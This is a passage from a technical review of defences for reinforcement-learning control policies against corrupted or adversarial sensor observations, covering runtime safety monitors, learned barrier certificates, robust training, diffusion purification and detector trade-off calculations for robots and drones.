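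Theoretical guarantees often assume that this requirement is met. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tests a safety filter in simulated driving, states that its theory assumes a feasible fallback action. In the simulator, the small set of possible actions provides one. The paper adds that continuous control may need a more sophisticated way to find a safe action.

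Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, built a monitor around this requirement. Their humanoid robot has a separate balancing policy as its fallback. Instead of asking whether an observation is unusual, the monitor estimates whether the balancing policy could still save the robot:

V(x) = the expected lowest value of g over the next 3 seconds, with the balancing policy in control from state x

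The function g is zero or below when the robot stands upright and almost still, and positive otherwise. A low V therefore means recovery is likely. The monitor hands control to the balancing policy when V rises above −0.2, and that policy stays in control until the robot is stationary.

The monitor also hands over control when its estimate of V is uncertain, because a network can make overconfident predictions for states unlike its training data. To reduce that uncertainty, another policy pushes the simulated robot into unfamiliar states during training, and the balancing policy tries to recover. With this training, the monitor recognised 89% of recoverable states after hard pushes, up from 67%. It hands over needlessly when it fails to recognise a recoverable state.

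The researchers tested the monitor on a healthy walking policy and on one with severe observation noise and sensor blackouts, in 4,096 simulated trials per setting. The table gives percentages of trials.

| Walking policy and pushes | Falls without monitor | Falls with monitor | Handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, no pushes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Healthy, pushes of up to 0.3 s | 12.2 | 8.9 | 20.2 |
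| Degraded, no pushes | 35.0 | 10.6 | 93.3 |
| Degraded, pushes of up to 0.3 s | 47.8 | 20.8 | 94.8 |

With the degraded policy and no pushes, the handover prevented about 70% of falls. But the monitor interrupted 93% of trials, when only 35% would have ended in a fall. So many interruptions make sense if the aim is to protect an expensive robot while its walking policy is still under development, but they would be a poor result for a robot that has to finish a task. The healthy policy caused no false alarms in undisturbed walking, so the frequent handovers are due more to the degraded policy than to a badly set threshold.

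The study describes the noise and blackouts as affecting the walking policy. The monitor and the balancing policy may have received better readings, in which case the results do not cover a fault that affects all three. On the real robot, the monitor depends on a network that estimates body speed and height from the robot's own sensors, so a sensor fault could also cause errors in the monitor.

Some falls happen too quickly for any recovery. In the hardest tests of the healthy policy, the monitor first predicted a fall with high confidence an average of 0.58 seconds before the torso hit the ground. Feng and colleagues suggest using that time for a different fallback that limits the damage.

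Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, base their alarm on a barrier certificate. This is a function B of the state that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not rise on average from one step to the next. If all of this holds, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most B at the start. A learned B may stop meeting the last condition when the environment changes, so the monitor tests it by multiplying together a factor for each step:

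1 + λ(B after the step − B before the step)

The number λ sets how strongly a change in B affects the product. If λ is 5 and B rises by 0.1 at each step, the product grows by a factor of 1.5 per step and passes 10 after six steps. If B is valid, the probability that the product ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so a threshold of 10 causes a false alarm in at most 10% of episodes. Unlike a false-alarm rate per step, this limit covers the whole episode and does not require the steps to be independent.

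The researchers tested the monitor on a robot arm controlled by π0.5, with a predefined intervention after each alarm. Together, the monitor and intervention reduced the number of unsafe runs and took 0.43 milliseconds per step. The researchers chose a threshold that starts lower and rises over the episode, because failing to detect the arm leaving the safe workspace could have serious consequences. With their settings, the guaranteed limit on false alarms rises from 10% to about 27% of episodes, so the monitor could trigger many needless interventions even when the guarantee holds.

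All six faults in this test rotated or blocked the robot's commands or pushed its hand, while the observations stayed correct. The monitor calculates B from observed states, so if a faulty sensor keeps showing the hand safely inside the workspace, B might not rise and the intervention might never start.

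## Weighing and combining the two defences

False alarms reduce the return somewhat even when every sensor is working, and robust training can also lower the clean return. Whether either loss is worth accepting depends on how often observations go wrong, how badly the ordinary policy then performs, and how good the fallback is.

### When a detector raises the average return

Let V be a policy's clean return, W its attacked return and F the return of an episode in which the system switches to the fallback. Attacks occur in a share q of episodes. The detector raises an alarm in a share a of clean episodes (its false-alarm rate) and a share b of attacked ones (its detection rate). Without the detector, the average return is

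(1 − q)V + qW

With the detector, it is

(1 − q)[(1 − a)V + aF] + q[(1 − b)W + bF]

The difference between the two shows that the detector raises the average only if

q b (F − W) > (1 − q) a (V − F)

The left side is the reward that correct alarms save, and the right side is the reward that false alarms lose. If the fallback earns less than the policy does under attack, the left side is negative, and even a perfect detector lowers the average reward.

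Robust training changes V and W instead. If it lowers the clean return from V to V′ and raises the attacked return from W to W′, it increases the expected return when q(W′ − W) > (1 − q)(V − V′).

The 2020 SA-PPO experiments on Walker2d provide real values for V and W. Ordinary PPO scored 4,620 without an attack and 914 under the strongest one. SA-PPO trained with convex relaxation scored 4,487 and 2,076. Robust training therefore lowered the score by 133 points without an attack and raised it by 1,162 under the strongest one, so it gives a higher expected score when q is above 133/(133 + 1,162), or about 10%. This threshold is unreliable, because a gap of 133 points between two policies could easily be due to chance. SA-PPO trained with Langevin steps beat ordinary PPO on both scores, so that form of robust training would give a higher expected score at any q.

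The other values have to be assumed. Suppose the fallback earns F = 2,000 and the detector catches 90% of attacked episodes. The table gives the resulting average returns.

| System | q = 1% | q = 10% | q = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 4,583 | 4,249 | 3,508 |
| PPO, detector with 5% false alarms | 4,463 | 4,229 | 3,710 |
| PPO, detector with 1% false alarms | 4,567 | 4,324 | 3,783 |
| SA-PPO alone | 4,463 | 4,246 | 3,764 |
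| SA-PPO, detector with 5% false alarms | 4,339 | 4,127 | 3,656 |
| SA-PPO, detector with 1% false alarms | 4,438 | 4,217 | 3,726 |

At q = 10%, correct alarms add 98 points to PPO's average. False alarms subtract 118 points at a false-alarm rate of 5%, so the detector lowers the average by 20. At a rate of 1%, they subtract only 24, so the detector raises the average by 74. The gain and loss are equal at a false-alarm rate of about 4.1%.

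The detector never helps SA-PPO in this example because the fallback's return of 2,000 is below SA-PPO's attacked return of 2,076. At q = 10% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the fallback's return would have to exceed about 2,300 for a detector to help SA-PPO, compared with about 1,250 for PPO. Robust training therefore reduces the loss that a detector can prevent and raises the fallback return needed for the detector to help.

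### What the calculation assumes

The rates a and b apply to whole episodes, not single steps. A false-alarm rate of even 1% per step can produce a false alarm in almost every long episode.

The calculation also uses the same F after true and false alarms, although a fallback that relies on the faulty sensor would do worse after a true alarm. Repairing the observation instead of stopping makes false alarms much less harmful. On Walker2d, detect-and-denoise lowered PPO's clean return by only 27 points and raised its attacked return by 1,431, so by these figures it would raise average return once attacks affected about 2% of episodes.

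The result for SA-PPO depends heavily on W, and published returns under attack are often too high. In the 2026 retest with 2,328 adversaries, a policy trained with the SA penalty scored 6,129 on Walker2d without an attack and 401 under the most damaging one. With those scores, the same fallback and a 1% false-alarm rate, a detector would add about 107 points at q = 10%. A developer who overestimates a policy's robustness may therefore leave out a detector that would have helped.

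The detection rate b is fixed here, but an informed attacker can change it. Let U be the lowest return the attacker can cause without raising an alarm. The attacker can either stay undetected and reduce the return to U, or deliberately trigger the alarm and reduce it to about F. The worst-case return is then roughly the lower of U and F, or lower still if the attacker does harm before triggering the alarm. With F = 2,000, adding a detector to SA-PPO would let the attacker reduce the policy's return from 2,076 to 2,000 by setting off alarms.

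The same reasoning gives the best argument for combining the defences. A detector forces an attacker to use perturbations that look normal, and robust training limits the harm such perturbations can do, so each raises U in a different way. In the braking example, the residual detector catches a jump to 60 m, and the gentler policy limits the harm from a constant error of 2 m. The combination still fails if the error grows by 0.9 m per step. Every residual stays below the 1 m threshold, but after ten steps the reading is 9 m too long and the gentler policy no longer brakes in time. Preventing this would take a detector that adds up residuals, such as CUSUM, or a second sensor.

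### Rare disasters

An average gives little weight to rare events, however serious. If attacks affect one episode in a thousand, correct alarms raise PPO's average by about 1 point in the Walker2d example, while a 1% false-alarm rate lowers it by 26. Judged by the average alone, the detector is clearly not worth having.

But the simulated return doesn't include the price of a broken robot. Suppose that every attacked episode without an alarm causes damage worth L points, and that the fallback prevents it. The condition becomes

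q b (F − W + L) > (1 − q) a (V − F)

With one attack per thousand episodes, the detector is worthwhile if L exceeds about 28,000 points, roughly the score from six normal episodes. The loss from a fall that takes a robot out of service for a day could easily be larger.

The average return also doesn't show how attacked episodes differ from one another. An average of about 2,000 under attack could mean that the robot always walks half as far, or that it walks normally half the time and otherwise falls at once. A fallback that always stops the robot safely with 2,000 points would be better than the second case, even though the average is the same. A developer therefore needs to know both the average return and the share of episodes that end in a crash. The guaranteed bounds on false alarms and on the probability of failure are more useful here than a more precise average.

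### Choosing an action for every state that might be true

*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) combines a robust decision rule with an external component that narrows down the true state. Both parts run at every step, so the method has no alarm.

The decision rule is pessimistic. If M is the set of states that might be true, the agent takes the action a with the highest worst-case value:

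max over a of [ min over m in M of Q(m, a) ]

Suppose the car reads a distance of 21 m with a perturbation budget of 2 m, so the true distance is between 19 m and 23 m. Braking is worth 40 at 19 m and 45 at 23 m, while coasting is worth 10 at 19 m and 50 at 23 m. The car brakes because braking has the better worst case, 40 compared with 10. SA-DQN, by contrast, learns to keep its preferred action stable around each true state and then treats the reading as if it were true.

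The rule can be too cautious. If the true distance is 23 m, the car still plans for 19 m, a difference of twice the budget. Sun and Zheng prove a bound on the resulting loss, but it contains the factor (1 + γ)/(1 − γ)², which is 19,900 for γ = 0.99, and grows with the number of states. In practice, they address this by making M smaller in two ways.

For short lists of numbers, such as coordinates, Sun and Zheng use a recurrent network to propose 30 possible true states from past observations and actions. This history narrows the range of possible states, as memory did for the braking car. For images, they use a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise step by step. Changing each pixel a little produces an image that the game could never have drawn, and the diffusion model moves it back towards real game frames and returns four candidates. They call the coordinate version BP-DQN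 and the image version DP-DQN. Both start from an ordinary DQN and train for another million frames.

DP-DQN's advantage appears at large budgets. Against PA-AD, the learned adversary from earlier sections, with a budget of 15/255, it scored 19.3 on Pong, although it had trained with a budget of only 1/255. SA-DQN scored −20 and WocaR-RL −21. On Freeway at the same large budget, DP-DQN scored 28.8 and RADIAL scored 21.6, about what a policy earns by always moving forward and ignoring the screen. At 3/255, however, RADIAL led by 33.4 to 28.3, and it also had the higher clean score.

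An ablation in the same study comes close to a two-by-two experiment. The ordinary DQN from the main results supplies the "neither" column.

| Test | Neither | Worst-case choice only | Inferred or purified state only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a goal and a bomb, gradient attack | −53 | −71 | 46 | 176 |
| Pong, PA-AD at 15/255 | −21 | −21 | 18.8 | 19.3 |

Sun and Zheng conclude that both parts matter. The grid results support this, because a false position there is usually another valid position, so cleaning cannot reveal the error. In Pong, purification accounts for nearly all of the gain. The remaining half point is too small to mean much with only ten test episodes.

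The "worst-case choice only" column probably understates how well robust training performs. Sun and Zheng filled it by taking a policy trained to work with inferred or purified states and giving it random samples from the perturbation set instead. A policy trained from the start to work without the external component might have done better, as SA-DQN and RADIAL do at small budgets.

The purifier is also slow. In Pong, DP-DQN processed 6.6 frames per second, compared with 502 for SA-DQN. A faster diffusion model reached 93 frames per second but scored somewhat lower under large attacks. Sun and Zheng say that DP-DQN does not need to know the perturbation budget, but on Pong they varied the faster version's noise and denoising settings by attack and budget. A developer who does not know the attack in advance would not know which settings to choose.

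The attack used in training searches for perturbations against the Q-network and leaves out the purifier, so it is not an adaptive test of the whole system. A more basic weakness is that purifying an image cannot help when the false image has no noise to remove. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a diffusion model to produce realistic images with a different meaning, such as a crossing without its pedestrian. These attacks reduced rewards by more than half, even against diffusion-based defences. They don't keep to a small budget per pixel, so the earlier scores at 15/255 still stand.

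### Detecting an attack from missing reward

Havens, Jiang and Sarkar (2018), in *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries*, built a system with two policies, one for normal operation and one for attacks. A master agent chooses between them at each step. It does not use the observations directly, but checks whether the rewards match what the policies expect. The simplest form of this signal is the one-step advantage:

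r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V is a policy's estimate of future return. Suppose V is 50 for the observed state, the policy receives a reward of 1, and V is 20 for the next state. With γ = 0.99, the advantage is 1 + 19.8 − 50 = −29.2, which suggests that the observation did not match the actual situation.

Reward depends on the true state, so it acts like an independent sensor and avoids the main limit on detectors that receive only corrupted observations. That works only if the system measures reward during operation and the attacker can't alter it. Many deployed robots don't measure reward. Havens and colleagues also acknowledge that the alarm comes late, because the agent must lose some reward before it can detect the loss.

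The two policies keep learning during operation, and separating them prevents attacked episodes from degrading the normal policy. Suppose normal operation is worth 100, operation under attack is worth 0, and conditions have a 0.5% chance of changing at each step. The system then spends half its time in each condition, so a single policy's value estimate averages 50. The estimate for a policy that learns only from steps that begin in normal conditions is 99.5. If the chance of a change is 50% per step, both estimates are 50 and separation loses this advantage.

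The experiments roughly followed this pattern. With slow changes, the clean return was 0.99 of normal for the two-policy system and 0.47 for a single PPO policy; with rapid changes, it was 0.95 and 0.79. But an oracle signalled to the master agent when attacks were taking place, so these results measure the value of switching with perfect detection. Havens and colleagues show the learned master agent only on a simple task, balancing a pole on a cart. There it mostly chose different policies for normal and attacked periods, each of which lasted thousands of steps. The attacks were random noise or random offsets, not perturbations chosen to do the most harm.

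On Hopper, the two-policy system had a much higher return than the single policy in normal conditions but a lower one under attack. In the cost condition, F was below W, so the switch lowered the return even though the oracle made no mistakes. The single policy was partly robust because it had also learned from attacked episodes.

Later designs change what the detector looks for or how the system chooses among policies. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) trains a classifier to recognise states from which an attack could lead to an unsafe outcome. When it detects such a state, the system switches to an auxiliary policy. This policy's training reward comes partly from the classifier, so the policy learns to return to states classified as safe. Because the classifier detects vulnerable states rather than abnormal ones, the system can act before an attack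 succeeds. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) prepares a set of policies and chooses among them during operation, which suits attacks that start and stop. The paper tested this method against intermittent PA-AD attacks on the simulated robot Ant.

### Adding robustness after training

A developer with a trained policy may want to make it robust without starting again. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) compares robust training with later retraining. In the study, four agents share one PPO policy and must reach their goals on an 8 × 8 grid. Each agent observes only the 5 × 5 block of cells around it, and one agent's mistake can block the others.

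The first robust method, Adv-PPO, trains on perturbed observations and adds an SA penalty and a penalty for sensitivity to random noise. The second method then continues training with a term called MACER, which rewards a large certified radius under randomised smoothing. For comparison, Ahmed trained copies of finished policies to have a large radius, using only recorded episodes from the originals. The study calls these copies "post-hoc" defences, but they are retrained policies rather than external detectors.

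The table gives the percentage of agents that reached their goals. The worst case is the lowest result among 21 settings, which include gradient attacks and several kinds of sensor noise.

| Policy | Clean | Mean under attack | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 95.8 | 73.3 | 2.5 |
| PPO, retrained copy | 59.2 | 65.0 | 8.3 |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7 | 92.4 | 59.2 |
| Adv-PPO, retrained copy | 57.5 | 61.4 | 0.8 |
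| Adv-PPO, continued with MACER | 95.0 | 94.8 | 77.5 |

The retrained copies had the largest certified radii but failed at the task, even without an attack. According to Ahmed, a copy soon makes slightly different moves from the original and reaches states missing from the recordings. Continued training avoids this because the policy keeps learning from the states it visits. Applying the smoothing procedure to the policies without retraining them also reduced clean success to about 65%.

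These results are a reason not to change a policy using old recordings alone, but they provide little evidence about detectors, which usually leave the policy unchanged until an alarm. There are also reasons to be cautious about the attack figures. A one-step gradient attack with a budget of 0.20 reduced ordinary PPO to 2.5%, while a ten-step search with the same budget and five random starts left it at 72.5%. The longer search evidently missed perturbations that were much more harmful than those it found. The policies ranked in the same order under both attacks, but under the longer search the best one beat PPO by only 10 points at that budget. The grid is also small, and the best policy's three runs all continued from a single training run.

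### Drones trained on false positions

For the drone traffic described in the previous section, both kinds of defence exist, though not yet in one system. Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, trained a policy on false positions. At each step, the adversary replaces the whole traffic picture with probability R. The replacement is

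false state = true state − κ × sign(gradient of V)

where κ limits each error. The limits for position and speed are the same as in the filter tests, and headings can be wrong by up to 5 degrees. V is the value estimate of an ordinary policy trained beforehand. The formula moves every number as far as the limit allows in the direction that lowers V, so it needs only one gradient calculation. If V curves within the allowed range, the formula can miss the lowest value, by an amount that grows with the square of the limits.

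The training uses two penalties. One makes the policy respond similarly to true and false traffic pictures, and without it the policy did badly once R passed about 0.5. The other keeps the policy close to the ordinary policy when positions are accurate. Near-collisions were frequent even with accurate positions when this second penalty was removed.

With accurate positions, the robust and ordinary policies were about equally safe. Near-collisions stayed close to zero up to R = 0.25 for the ordinary policy and R = 0.35 for the robust one. At R = 0.95, the ordinary policy had about 18 per episode and the robust policy about 5. Zongo and colleagues also derive a bound on the loss that grows in proportion to R, but it is loose. With γ = 0.99, R = 0.35 and an average KL divergence of 0.005 between responses to true and false pictures, the bound is about 3.5 times the largest possible value, although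 the loss can never exceed twice that value.

The adversary chooses each false observation independently of the last. A real spoofer may take over the positioning signal and shift the reported location slowly enough to look plausible. Zongo and colleagues expect the robust policy's advantage to shrink as attacks become more persistent. They compared the robust policy only with the ordinary one, so it is unclear whether a simpler method, such as training with random position noise, would have done as well.

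Zongo and Wei tested the observation filter on an ordinary policy. They conjecture that it would also help this robust policy, but they have not tested the combination. In their view, training improves the policy's response to danger it detects, while the filter ensures that it detects danger even when the observed positions are wrong.

Robust training may teach the policy to discount apparent danger, which is a reason to doubt the conjecture. The reward falls when other drones are close, so the false state with the lowest value usually makes traffic look closer than it is. The policy trains on such states and is penalised for responding differently to them. The filter also makes traffic look closer, so the robust policy might ignore part of the filter's warning.

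The published figures can't settle the question, because the two studies use R differently. In the robust-policy study, R is the probability that the adversary replaces the traffic picture, while in the filter study it is the weight given to the false position when it is blended with the true one. The adversary in the filter tests also made traffic look farther away. At R = 1 in those tests, the ordinary policy had only 0.67 near-collisions per episode, compared with about 18 at R = 0.95 in the robust-policy study.

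### The missing two-by-two experiment

To find out directly whether the defences complement each other, researchers could test an ordinary policy and a robust one, each with and without a detector and fallback. No published experiment seems to have tested all four combinations with attacks designed against each complete system.

Several studies partly test how robust training and anomaly detection work together. Xiong and colleagues tested ordinary policies with and without detect-and-denoise, but tested robustly trained ATLA policies only without it. Their adaptive attacks often did less harm than the original ones. Sun and Zheng's ablation tests each defence alone, both together and neither, but its purifier does not flag anomalies and its policy is trained to depend on the purifier.

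The closest match may be *DMBP* (Yang and Xu, 2024), which places a diffusion model in front of an offline reinforcement learning policy to remove perturbations from its observations. According to *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025), Yang and Xu used it with both an ordinary method, TD3BC, and a robust one, *RORL* (2022). RORL keeps value estimates similar for neighbouring states and pessimistic for states that the training data does not cover. The perturbations included random noise and attacks on the action and the Q-value. But DMBP repairs every observation, so the experiments do not test a detector's false alarms or a handover. The developer also has to set the amount of denoising to match the type and size of the noise.

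A full experiment could use the simulated robots from earlier tests and proceed as follows:

1. Train at least ten ordinary and ten robust policies with the same algorithm and the same number of simulated steps.
2. Fit a separate detector to each policy, and set every threshold to the same false-alarm rate per episode.
3. Give all systems with a detector the same fallback, and measure its return after true and false alarms separately.
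4. Train new adversaries against each of the four complete systems, with the same computing budget for each.
5. Repeat the tests with errors beyond the training budget, slow sensor drift, missing readings and changed physics.

The adversaries need more information than in ordinary robustness tests. A detector such as CUSUM accumulates scores over time, so the worst perturbation depends on the detector's running total as well as on the robot's state. If the adversary observes both, and the simulation includes the switch to the fallback, finding the worst attack is again an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The adversary then needs no separate reward for avoiding alarms, because it can learn when to avoid detection and when to trigger an alarm deliberately.

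Two controls would make the results easier to interpret. One raises random alarms that match the detector's in rate and timing, to show how much of the benefit comes simply from using the fallback more often. The other uses an oracle that detects every attack immediately, to show how much a better detector could add.

The main result would be a difference between two differences:

(robust with detector − robust alone) − (ordinary with detector − ordinary alone)

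A positive number means a detector helps a robust policy more than an ordinary one, and a negative number means the defences partly replace each other. In the Walker2d example with q = 10% and 1% false alarms, the number is −29 − 74 = −103. The experiment's results should include a separate number for average return, worst return and the share of episodes that end in a crash, because the defences could overlap on one measure and complement each other on another.

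The test also needs enough clean episodes to measure the false-alarm rate precisely. If the true rate is 1%, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points with 1,000 clean episodes and about 1 point with 100. An error of 1 point is too large if the detector is worth using at a false-alarm rate of 1% but not at 5%.

The amount of computing required is probably one reason nobody seems to have run the full experiment. The 2026 adversary sweeps took 1,382 CPU-hours per policy. At that rate, testing four systems on three robots would take about 16,600 CPU-hours with one policy for each combination, and about 166,000 with ten. A smaller experiment could start with the drone simulator, for which the ordinary policy, the robust policy and the filter already exist. Running them against the same adversaries would test the conjecture that filtering and robust training complement each other, though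 it would not test an alarm.
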